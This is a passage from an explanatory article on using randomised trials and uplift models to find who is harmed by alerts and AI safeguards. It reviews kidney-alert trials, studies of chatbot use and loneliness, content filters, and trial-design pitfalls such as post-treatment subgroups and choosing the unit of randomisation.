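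The size of the effect is also doubtful. In the non-teaching hospitals, the risk of death was 1.82 times as high with alerts as without. Adjusting for patients' health at the start reduced this to 1.58 times, with an interval from 1.08 to 2.31, so some of the excess arose because the alert group had sicker patients. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a comparison with about 380 patients per arm can reliably detect a difference in deaths only if it is about 7 points or more. A smaller real increase would usually have reached significance only when chance exaggerated it, so any true harm was probably smaller than the table's figures.

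The researchers also looked for a mechanism behind the excess deaths. *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results* (Coons, 2021) reports that F. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, first suspected an error in the computer code and then expected to find that doctors had given too much fluid. His team tested fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts on the record as possible explanations. In a later talk, *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, Wilson (2025) showed that none of these factors explained more than about 3% of the excess deaths. The two hospitals had only 92 deaths, too few for the analysis to find a subtle mechanism.

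Wilson came to think that looking for a single mechanism was a mistake. If the alerts had saved lives, nobody would have expected one change in care to explain it, and the alerts might likewise have harmed different patients in different ways. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an alert could distract staff from more urgent work, or lead a doctor to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Large teaching hospitals may also have systems for catching mistakes, such as wrong drug doses, that smaller hospitals lack.

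If the alerts caused harm by distracting staff, the trial may have understated that harm. The same staff cared for both groups, so time lost to one patient's alert could have harmed a control patient and made the groups' outcomes look more alike. This would break the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If doctors learned from the alerts to spot kidney injury in control patients, that would have hidden any benefit in the same way, though the researchers found no sign that the effect changed over time.

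Wilson and colleagues call their findings on the non-teaching hospitals a source of hypotheses and say it is too early to blame non-teaching status. But they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", a firmer conclusion than a borderline test result supports. A fair reading is that alerts may well have killed some patients in these hospitals, and that only another trial in similar hospitals could settle whether they did.

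### Later evidence on alerts

A composite outcome can hide harm because it counts a death the same as a modest worsening of kidney function. *Covariate Adjustment for Time-Restricted Marginal Win Statistics in Randomized Trials* (2026) reanalysed all 6,030 patients, ranking death as the most serious outcome, then dialysis, then worsening kidney injury. Methods of this kind pair patients from the two groups and compare them on the most serious outcome first, moving to a less serious one only if they tie. The reanalysis found little evidence that the alerts helped, but it compared the two groups as a whole, so it does not show whether the alerts did harm in particular hospitals.

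*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a systematic review published in 2024, combined this trial with other studies. It found no clear effect on deaths. Alerts may have slowed the progression of kidney injury, but they were associated with more dialysis. Doctors may have recognised more patients who needed dialysis, or they may have given it to some who didn't. Because the review pooled average effects, its results can't be used to confirm or rule out the pattern in the non-teaching hospitals.

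Xie and colleagues studied alerts across Wales by comparing patients just above and just below the 50% rise in creatinine that triggers most of them. Patients with a 51% rise should resemble those with a 49% rise apart from the alert. Among hospital patients, the estimated effect of an alert on deaths within a year was +1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.1 to +4.7). The effect did not vary meaningfully with sex, poverty, rural residence or several health conditions. The interval is wide enough to include a serious harm, and the comparison applies only to patients near the threshold.

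Wilson's group also tried to give doctors something more useful to do. In one trial of 5,060 patients, alerts pointed out drugs the patient was taking that might damage the kidneys. Wilson reported in a 2025 talk that 10.0% of patients died with these alerts and 11.2% without them, a difference within the range of chance. In another trial, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the records of 4,003 patients and wrote individual advice for those in the intervention group. Staff carried out 34% of the recommendations within a day, compared with 24% when they could not see the advice, but 9.6% of patients died with the advice and 9.2% without it. Wilson concludes that an alert can work only if doctors are unaware of the problem, care about it, can act on it and have an action available that changes the outcome. A crisis referral has to meet similar conditions, and it fails the first if the user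 already knows the helpline's number.

### Following the score or doing the opposite

The group then tested uplift scores directly in a new trial, ELAIA-3. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* describes the design. At four teaching hospitals, a model scored every eligible patient before any alert appeared. Alerts appeared only for patients with scores above 0.5 in the "recommended" arm, and only for those with scores below 0.5 in the "anti-recommended" arm. The outcome was again worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days.

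The listing calls the score a "probability of benefit", which makes more sense as the model's confidence that patients of a given kind do better with an alert than without one. It can hardly be the chance that an alert would spare a particular patient a bad outcome, because no trial can measure that chance for an individual. Also, only about 21% of patients without alerts in the 2021 trial had such an outcome, so few patients could have had a chance above 50% of being spared one.

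Randomising patients to follow or defy the score sounds unlike an ordinary trial, but within each score group it comes to the same thing:

| | Recommended arm | Anti-recommended arm |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Alert | No alert |
| Low score | No alert | Alert |

Within each row, chance alone decides who gets the alert. The difference between the two cells in the bottom row is therefore an unbiased estimate of the alert's average effect on low-scoring patients. If they do worse with the alert, the model has identified a group that the alert harms. As with sample splitting, the estimate is valid even if the model's predictions are wrong. An ordinary trial that calculated the scores in secret and assigned the alerts at random would produce the same four cells.

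Comparing the two arms as a whole answers another question. Let p_H and p_L be the shares of patients with high and low scores, and τ_H and τ_L the alert's average effects on their chances of doing well. Then

recommended − anti-recommended = p_H τ_H − p_L τ_L

The recommended arm gains when the alert helps high-scoring patients and when it harms low-scoring ones, and the total does not reveal how much came from each. Suppose that a company ran this design on the invented safeguard, with a model that recommends it for everyone except distressed users. In the recommended arm, 73.2% of users would do well, compared with 68% in the anti-recommended arm, a difference of 5.2 points:

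0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × (−10) = 5.2

Now suppose instead that the safeguard raised the share doing well by 9 points among other users and by 10 points among distressed users. The difference would be the same:

0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

In this second case the safeguard helps distressed users the most, yet the recommended arm, which withholds it from them, still has much better results than the anti-recommended arm. That is because the anti-recommended arm withholds the safeguard from four fifths of users. A company that reported only the difference between arms could use it to justify taking a helpful safeguard away from the people who need it. The plan has to include the comparison between the cells in the bottom row from the start.

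### What happened to ELAIA-3

Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists the trial as first submitted in 2016. The trial began in February 2024 and finished collecting data on its main outcome that August. The investigators posted results to the official registry in October 2025 but do not appear to have published them in a journal. Registry entries usually report outcomes by arm, and each arm here mixes patients with high and low scores, so showing whether alerts harmed the low-scoring group would take a published analysis by score group.

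Both listings give an enrolment of 2,046 patients, and the trial took place only in teaching hospitals. That fits Coons's report that Wilson's group redesigned its ongoing trials after the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals. The redesigned trials would start only in teaching hospitals and pause for a safety analysis at 50% of recruitment before expanding to non-teaching ones. Neither listing mentions such an expansion for ELAIA-3.

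If half of the patients had low scores, the trial's key comparison would have had about 510 patients in each group. With bad outcomes in about a fifth of patients, that is enough to reliably detect only a harm of about 7 percentage points or more. The trial also left out the kind of hospital where the 2021 trial had found evidence of harm, so even a reassuring result would not address that trial's most worrying finding.

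### The ethics of the anti-recommended arm

Patients in the 2021 trial did not consent to take part. Coons reports that the review boards waived consent on three grounds. Telling a doctor about a patient's kidney injury did not seem to infringe the patient's rights or welfare, researchers could not ask patients to keep their diagnosis from their doctors, and the alert seemed to carry minimal risk because it only collected facts already in the record. The boards asked whether an inexperienced junior doctor might react badly to the alert, but decided that widely available information was safe to share. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which reports the 5,060-patient trial, similarly explains that consent was waived because asking for it would itself have worked as an alert.

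Trials of a crisis referral face the same difficulty, since telling users that they might not see a helpline number would remind them that helplines exist. The hospital trial shows that a message seeming harmless is not enough to justify a waiver of consent. The boards kept waivers for most alert studies but asked for closer monitoring. This was justified because an outside board had reviewed the 2021 trial four times without breaking down the results by hospital, and the only formal interim analysis came before the two non-teaching hospitals had joined.

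Another objection is that the anti-recommended arm deliberately gives each patient the option that the researchers' own model predicts is worse. A patient who trusted the model's prediction would refuse to join that arm. ELAIA-3 excluded people who had opted out of research on their health records, but not opting out of research in general is very different from agreeing to receive the option predicted to be worse.

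Randomised trials are usually defended on the grounds that experts do not yet know which option is better, a condition called equipoise, and that defence applies here too. The published case for the scores rested mostly on small changes in creatinine among a few hundred patients, and the larger trial had not confirmed which patients gain. Low-scoring patients in the anti-recommended arm got an alert that many hospitals show for every patient with kidney injury. If the arms were equal in size, each patient also had the same even chance of an alert as in the 2021 trial, and not having scores would not have made the earlier patients any better off. The defence weakens as evidence for the model builds up, and if one large trial had already validated the model, it would be hard to justify going against its recommendations in a second.

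A hospital or company can often avoid the most objectionable part of a full experiment, which is withholding the alert from people whom the model expects to benefit. Where everyone already gets the alert, researchers can keep it for high-scoring people and randomise it only among low-scoring ones. This gives the same direct estimate of harm in the low-scoring group and, if half of the participants have low scores, needs only half as many people in the randomised comparison. However, it doesn't test the alert's effect on the high-scoring group, so researchers would not discover if the alert helps nobody.

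For a crisis referral, that loss seems worth accepting. An anti-recommended arm would withhold the referral from users expected to gain from it, and a mistake could lead to a death. Randomising only among users whom the model expects the referral to harm is easier to defend, though the model could be wrong about them too. The company could give those users a more gently worded referral instead of none, and an independent board could check outcomes separately by score group and by app during the trial.

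## Randomised trials of AI assistants, warnings and filters

No published randomised trial appears to have measured how a break reminder, a crisis referral or a "not human" notice affects the wellbeing of an assistant's users. In the closest trials, researchers have paid people to stop using assistants, assigned them to different kinds of chatbot or varied a chatbot's safety instructions. Researchers have also tested filters on social networks, with far more people.

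### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device. This was a very strong form of break reminder, since users could not dismiss it with a click and earned $80 for complying.

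Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03), roughly enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support, but their mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

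Zhao and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with people's daily time using AI or the age of their ChatGPT account, both recorded before the break. Daily time made no difference (p = 0.97), but loneliness fell more among people with older accounts (p = 0.02). If the researchers measured account age in standard deviations, as is usual, their estimates imply almost no effect for people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer than average, and a slight rise in loneliness for those with the newest accounts. That slight rise is weak evidence of a harmed group, because it comes from extending a straight line to the edge of the data. Correcting for having tested two features would also raise the p-value to about 0.04.

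At the end of the 14 days, 8.8% of comments from the long-break group described worse or mixed social lives, 41.5% described better ones, and 42.3% described little or no change. If everyone who finished the study commented, the 8.8% represents about 23 people. The break from AI may have been bad for them, but the comments aren't enough to show it, because there could be another cause, such as a friend moving away or work becoming busier. Zhao and colleagues analysed these comments only for the long-break group, so it is unknown how many people in the one-day group would have written the same.

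The trial probably included few of the people a break would hurt most. Anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week could not take part. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because nobody else is awake might react very differently. A useful next trial would recruit such people and test whether the effects of a break depend on how lonely they were at the start.

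The one-day group also had a higher dropout rate (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because its participants stood to earn much less. Reweighting the data to account for this gave similar results.

Break reminders are a much weaker intervention than a paid, enforced break. If a reminder had a tenth of the enforced break's effect on loneliness, a trial would need about a hundred times as many people to detect it.

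### Heavy use during a trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice, which made nine groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use but cannot show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that the time of year could explain this.

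People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and with less contact with other people. The researchers describe this link as a correlation. It does not show that the chatbot harmed heavy users, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may turn to a chatbot more often and would have become lonelier without it too. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that cannot account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week.

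Uplift modelling compares people with the same features in different arms of a trial, which works only if the intervention cannot have changed those features. Comparing people who were heavy users during the trial in one arm with those in the other can therefore mislead, because the intervention may have affected who became a heavy user.

Suppose the developers in the invented example test a break reminder that has no effect on anyone's wellbeing but persuades many people to spend less time on the app. Each arm has 200 distressed users, of whom 30% do well, and 800 others, of whom 80% do well. Without the reminder, 150 distressed users and 250 others use the app heavily. With it, the number of distressed heavy users is still 150, but the number of other heavy users falls to 50.

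| Use during the trial | Doing well without the reminder | Doing well with it | Apparent effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 245 of 400 (61.3%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | −18.8 |
| Light | 455 of 600 (75.8%) | 615 of 800 (76.9%) | +1.0 |
| All users | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 0 |

The reminder harmed nobody, but it seems to do serious harm to heavy users because it moved 200 people, most of whom were doing well, out of the heavy group. A company that believed this table might switch off the reminder to prevent harm that doesn't exist.

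The same problem affects the OpenAI and MIT trial. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text chatbot, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Fang and colleagues report that both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, but that this advantage faded among the people who used them most. The first result adjusts for time spent and the second depends on it. Because the voices changed how long people talked, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison in either case.

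The trial also recorded participants' characteristics before it began. People with a strong tendency towards attachment, and those who avoided their own emotions, tended to be lonelier by the end. Because every participant used a chatbot, this shows only that such people were at greater risk of loneliness. They might have become just as lonely without one.

Among people who had little social contact at the start, those assigned personal topics ended up with less contact than those who chose their own topics (p = 0.02). If this result held up, they would be a harmed group of the kind that uplift models are used to find. But the researchers tested many combinations of features, topics and outcomes, so the result is tentative and needs testing in another trial.

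Even a feature labelled "initial" may be measured after treatment has begun. The expressive voice seemed to reduce emotional dependence among people who were highly dependent at first. But Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of conversations with the assigned chatbot, which could already have altered it.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 participants to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends.

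That finding is weak evidence about who was harmed. The researchers first asked how humanlike Replika seemed when participants had already used it for a week, so this opinion, too, formed during the trial. Their measure of the size of the impact also ignored its direction, so someone who thought the chatbot had badly damaged their friendships got the same score as someone who thought it had greatly improved them. Participants also had to judge how their relationships would have gone without the chatbot, which they could not observe either.

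Guingrich and Graziano did have a suitable feature, because on the first day, before anyone knew their assignment, they measured how much each person wanted company and support. People who wanted these more tended to see Replika as more humanlike later. Comparing loneliness between the Replika and word-game groups, separately for people with a strong and a weak desire for company, would estimate uplift directly.

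### People who get worse during a trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) looked for harm to individuals. They randomly assigned 2,302 adults in the United Kingdom to nine groups, and each participant talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Among the eight, the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions, including how much the instructions emphasised safety, so the trial randomised something close to a safeguard.

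The safety instructions slightly reduced the amount of advice the chatbot gave, but harmful advice was about as common with them as without, and they had no detectable effect on participants' wellbeing. Harmful advice was rare in both cases. A separate filter checked each reply and replaced any that it classified as harmful. When the researchers later reviewed the replies it had caught, they found that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. Every participant had the filter and received information about mental health support, so the trial cannot show who gained or lost from either.

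Discussing a personal problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing hobbies did, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. By then, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and they had improved more than those who had not.

People who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who ignored them, by 0.17 on the researchers' wellbeing scale, compared with 0.11 for personal advice. The 0.11 difference is therefore weak evidence that the personal advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Following advice is another behaviour during the trial, so it cannot define the groups in an uplift analysis.

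The researchers then counted people whose symptoms had worsened, using two short questionnaires on depression and anxiety. They looked for scores that crossed the threshold for a possible clinical problem and for scores that rose by at least two points. On these measures, about 6–8% of participants deteriorated in each of the nine groups, including the one that talked about hobbies.

A deterioration rate of 6–8% does not mean that AI advice harmed 6–8% of users. Deterioration means that someone is worse than before the conversation, whereas harm means that they are worse off than they would have been without it. Depression and anxiety come and go, so some people will feel worse in three weeks whatever they discuss today. Someone who improved during the trial may also have been harmed, if they would have improved more without the intervention.

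Unusual starting scores also make results harder to interpret, because a person who begins a trial on an especially good or bad day will probably score closer to their average later. Fang and colleagues note that this effect, called regression to the mean, could explain why the loneliest participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial tended to become less lonely and the most sociable tended to become less sociable. A company that tracked only its most cheerful users could likewise find that any safeguard seemed to make them feel worse.

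An intervention can harm some people even when equal shares of people get worse in both arms of a trial, because it could benefit equally many others. If 7% got worse in each arm, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 7% under Kallus's bounds.

The comparison could also have missed a real increase in the average rate. Only about 240 people in the hobby group completed the follow-up. If 7% of them would normally get worse, the trial could reliably detect an increase only if personal advice raised the rate to about 12% or more.

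Counting people who get worse is still worthwhile in a trial if researchers compare the counts between arms. They could also compare the arms within groups defined in advance, such as people whose scores were already close to the clinical threshold. Without a holdout, a company could not tell whether a rise in deterioration came from its safeguard or from the time of year.

### Filters and chatbots on social networks

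Trials of content filters have been much larger. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid comments that someone had reported and that its software judged likely to break the rules. Many people had already seen most of these comments before the filter hid them, so users saw only 12% fewer offensive comments than the control group. In the second, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

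Neither filter changed how often people visited the site, how much they read or how much they wrote. Users with the second filter saw comments that were slightly less toxic on average, but they did not write fewer offensive comments.

Grüning and Katsaros tested whether the filters had helped some users and hindered others. They grouped people by how often they had visited, whether they had posted and whether they had seen offensive content in the 30 days before joining the trial. The filter could not have affected this earlier behaviour, so comparing the arms within each group was a fair test. They found no change in visits, reading or writing in any group. For the second trial, they ran these tests on 40,000 of the 100,000 users. The smallest group contained 2,689 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations.

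These subgroup tests are the most thorough in any of the trials described here, but they measure only behaviour on the site, so they would not detect a user who became more anxious but visited as often as before. The trials also compared people with and without the filter on their feeds, so they were not designed to detect harm to the people whose posts it hid. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that they did not measure wellbeing and that new members might react differently from established ones.

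One of their statistical checks shows how easily a small sample can hide an effect. To save computing time, the researchers used random samples of 1,000 users to calculate Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour an effect over no effect. These generally supported their finding that behaviour had not changed. For views of offensive comments in the second trial, the Bayes factor was 0.099, or about ten to one in favour of no effect, but in the full data the filter had reduced those views by about 70%. Most people rarely see an offensive comment, so the sample contained too few views to reveal the drop. Trials of assistants could miss effects on suicidal crises for the same reason, since these crises are much rarer than offensive comments and many of the trials have fewer than 1,000 participants.

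Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, contacted Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed and asked whether they would talk to a chatbot about how they behaved online. The researchers randomly assigned the 893 who agreed to one of five versions of the chatbot or to a control group that never heard from it. Over the following four weeks, no version significantly changed how toxic people's comments were or how much they posted.

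The later versions of the chatbot avoided asking about the removed comment, and 34% of their conversations included some self-reflection, while 11% included hostility. The researchers therefore asked whether the chatbot might have improved some people's behaviour and worsened others'. They found that people who had reflective conversations changed no differently from people who had hostile ones, and concluded that mixed effects were probably not the main explanation.

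That conclusion relies on the same mistake as dividing people by heavy use. Only people who talked to the chatbot had a conversation to classify, so the control group contains no one to compare them with. Suppose the hostile participants had been having a bad week and would soon have calmed down, but the chatbot provoked them into carrying on, while it had no effect on the reflective participants. Neither group's behaviour would change, so the analysis would miss the harm.

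Foote and colleagues had the data for a better test. They had collected every participant's comments from the four weeks before the trial and found that people with more toxic records were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. They could have compared those people with members of the control group who had equally toxic records.

### Warnings during a conversation

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied warnings that appear while someone is using an assistant. For two weeks, 45 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude ran a browser extension that sent each reply to another AI model, which checked it for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence, flattery and claims to have human feelings. The extension hid the findings in the first week and displayed them in the second.

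This study was not randomised and had no control group. Everyone saw the warnings in the same week, so a difference between the two weeks could be due to the warnings, the work people were doing or having already answered a survey. Elangovan and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the changes solely to their tool.

Of the 45 participants, 44 said the warnings had made them more aware of possible harms. But in the week with warnings, participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often (an average of 2.93 on a five-point scale, down from 3.64). Some described the tool as a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged." This suggests that a warning system could do harm if users treat the absence of a warning as a guarantee. In a test on 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled themselves, the checker's labels for whether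 a conversation contained any problem matched theirs 75% of the time.

Participants rated 80% of warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters as helpful, but only 42% of those about a chatbot presenting itself as humanlike. The latter are the closest thing in any of the studies to a "not human" notice. However, the ratings are opinions about individual messages, and an irritating warning could still do some good.

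Turning the study into a trial would be simple, because the extension already recorded problems without showing them, as the kidney-alert software did for control patients. Researchers could show the warnings to a random half of users and hide them from the rest. They would need to compare results for all users in each half, not just for the replies that triggered a warning, because seeing one warning can change the rest of a conversation, including how many later replies trigger warnings.

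### The size of the trials

This table shows the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that each trial could reliably detect, estimated with the rule of thumb for sample sizes. The last column gives the figure for a group that makes up a fifth of users, like the distressed users in the invented example. The numbers per arm are approximate and assume that people were split evenly between arms.

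| Trial | Comparison | People per arm | Smallest effect, all users | Smallest effect, one user in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 90 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Foote and colleagues, later versions | One chatbot or none | 165 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | 250 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Fang and colleagues | One voice or text | 330 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
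| Luettgau and colleagues | Strong or minimal safety instructions | 970 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Grüning and Katsaros, second trial | Filter or no filter | 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Adjusting for people's starting scores and measuring them several times can reduce these figures considerably, which is how Zhao and colleagues detected an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Judging by the precision of that result, their trial could reliably have detected harm to a fifth of users only if the break had raised those users' loneliness by about 0.28 standard deviations, nearly three times the average benefit.

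Only the Nextdoor trials were large enough to detect a modest effect in a minority of users, and they did not measure wellbeing. The trials that did measure wellbeing could have detected a harmed group only if the harm was substantial or the group was large. The lack of reported harmed groups in those trials is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

None of these researchers reports fitting an uplift model and testing it on new users. When they looked for differences between users, they mostly examined one feature at a time, so they could have missed harm that depends on a combination of features, such as being both lonely and new to chatbots.

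The Nextdoor data would be a good place to start, because Grüning and Katsaros have made their data and code available and the records cover what people did before and after each filter began. An analyst could fit an uplift model to half of the users in the second trial, then check in the other half whether the users predicted to be put off by the filter did visit less. The result would concern a social network, not an assistant, but with 25,000 users per arm left for the check, the analysis would have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small harmed group.

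## Why random assignment breaks down in AI products

Random assignment makes two groups of users comparable on the day a trial begins. In an AI product, many things can spoil the comparison afterwards. A safeguard may appear in only a few conversations, and what users learn from one conversation affects how they behave in the next. Most of these problems have a partial remedy, but a company usually has to build it in before the trial starts.

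### Safeguards that appear only in flagged conversations

Comparing users whom the system flagged as at risk with everyone else gives a badly misleading estimate of a crisis referral's effect, though it is the easiest comparison to draw from a company's logs. Suppose the safeguard in the invented example appears only for distressed users. With it, 20% of them do well, compared with 80% of everyone else without it, so the safeguard seems to reduce the share doing well by 60 percentage points. But only 30% of the distressed users would have done well without it, so its true effect is −10 points, and the other 50 are the gap that already existed between the two groups. If the safeguard had instead raised the share of distressed users doing well to 40%, the same comparison would still make it look harmful, by 40 points.

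The remedy is to run the detector on everyone and randomise whether the safeguard appears when it fires. For users in the holdout, the software only logs the firing, as it did for control patients in the kidney-alert trial. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that logs alerts this way, though it assigned 181 primary care practices in advance instead of randomising at each alert. A model estimates patients' risk of an opioid overdose, and doctors in some practices see warnings about high-risk patients. A patient enters the trial at the first visit where an alert fires or, in practices that give usual care, where one would have fired. Before the trial, the alerts ran invisibly for four months so that the researchers could check the software and count the alerts. They expect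 results by mid-2027.

Logging also makes a trial much more sensitive. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) explains that analysts can compare just the triggered users in each arm, then multiply the difference by the share of users who trigger to get the average effect on everyone. If 5% of users trigger, this reduces the variance about twentyfold. Suppose a safeguard fires for 5% of users and reduces the share of them doing well from 30% to 20%, which lowers the share among all users by half a percentage point. If about 70% of all users do well, detecting that half-point drop would take about 134,000 users per arm. Detecting the 10-point drop among triggered users takes 300 of them per arm, or 6,000 users per arm in total.

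Some safeguards have no separate detector, because the developer has trained the model itself to refuse certain requests. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) deals with a similar problem in software that ranks product images. It computes both versions' rankings in the background and counts a case as triggered only if they differ. A company could likewise generate each reply with and without the safeguard. But the two replies would nearly always differ in wording, so the company would need a rule for deciding which differences matter.

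### Why only the first firing is clean

Users in both arms have the same experience until the safeguard first fires, so those who trigger it a first time are comparable. Comparing users by later firings has the same problem as comparing them by heavy use during a trial, because the safeguard may affect who triggers it again. For example, someone who disliked a referral may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

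In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) gives the example of two models that help users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the first writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages its users to bring it harder tasks. In the second round, the first model succeeds 72% of the time and the second 83%, even though the first does at least as well on every type of task. A company that compared second-round results would pick the worse model.

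Analysts can avoid this by including each user from the first time the trigger fires and counting everything that happens to them afterwards, even on days when it doesn't fire. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports that this is more common than counting only the sessions in which the trigger fired. Analysts should also check that the trigger fires for similar numbers of users in each arm, as *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) does for groups of connected users. A clear difference suggests that the intervention affects who sets off the trigger. Trusted Contact could well do this, because people who know that a friend may receive a message might say less. A fair comparison would then have to include everyone assigned to each arm, which requires far more users.

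Some users may have triggered a safeguard before the trial began. Hannah Li points out that people bring habits from an earlier model into a test of a new one. Those who have learned that a chatbot responds to despair by giving a phone number may no longer mention despair, so they never trigger the safeguard and the trial provides no evidence about them. They could be the people it harmed most. Testing only new accounts would help a little, but many of their owners will have used another assistant.

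### Messages, conversations, accounts and people

A company also has to choose what to randomise. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests that assigned each new conversation to a version of a programming agent, so the same person could use several versions. This works if one conversation does not affect the next. Crisis referrals do not meet that condition, because someone who sees a helpline number on Monday may still remember it on Tuesday, when a new conversation is assigned to the holdout. The assistant can also carry information between conversations. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude store facts about users, and many deployed systems add such memories to every new session.

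*Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (Offer-Westort and Dimmery, 2021) compares two Facebook tests of the same video player settings. One test gave each user a single setting for all videos, while the other assigned a setting separately to each video a user saw. The second test's estimates were about three times as precise, but they made the effects look about one and a half times as large as in the first. Videos in a feed share an internet connection, so a setting that uses more data does better when neighbouring videos use less. That advantage would shrink if Facebook gave every video the same setting.

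With referrals, the bias would probably run the other way, since holdout conversations would include people who already had the number. Wellbeing is even harder to study by conversation, because a score taken after four weeks can't be attributed to a single conversation. If everyone gets the referral in about half of their flagged conversations, there is also no comparison group that went without it.

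| What the company randomises | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | Does the safeguard change what the user writes next? | Earlier messages may already have had an effect |
| Each conversation | Does it change how the conversation goes? | Users and assistants may remember earlier conversations |
| Each account | How do users fare over several weeks with it? | One person may have several accounts, or several people may share one |
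| Each person | How do people fare across all their accounts? | The company has to link accounts, which raises privacy concerns |
| Each school or workplace | How do people fare when everyone around them has it? | The trial needs more users |

For most safeguards, the account is the best practical unit for random assignment. It is still imperfect because one person can count as several users by switching browsers or devices, as *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) notes. Companies could ask participants whether they have other accounts and check whether the results change when those who do are left out.

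Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital an AI chatbot before their appointments (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). They randomised appointments rather than patients, so someone with two appointments could be in both arms. As a check, they repeated the analysis using only each patient's first visit, which left 70% of the data. The chatbot still reduced prescriptions and increased diagnostic tests, but its apparent effects on antibiotics and repeat visits were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

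### Randomising the same person many times

Some trials of nudges are designed to randomise the same person repeatedly. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one. Each person could have up to 210 of these random decisions, and the outcome was the number of steps they took in the 30 minutes after each one. A company could test break reminders the same way, by deciding at random whether to show one each time a user reaches an hour of continuous use.

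Such a trial estimates the causal excursion effect, the average difference that an intervention makes at one moment:

β(t, s) = E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s]

Here Yₜ₊₁ is the outcome shortly after moment t, and 1 and 0 mean showing and not showing the reminder. Āₜ₋₁ is the person's history of earlier assignments, and s describes the context, such as the time of night. Iₜ = 1 means a reminder is appropriate at that moment. HeartSteps never sent suggestions to people who seemed to be driving, so it gives no evidence about drivers.

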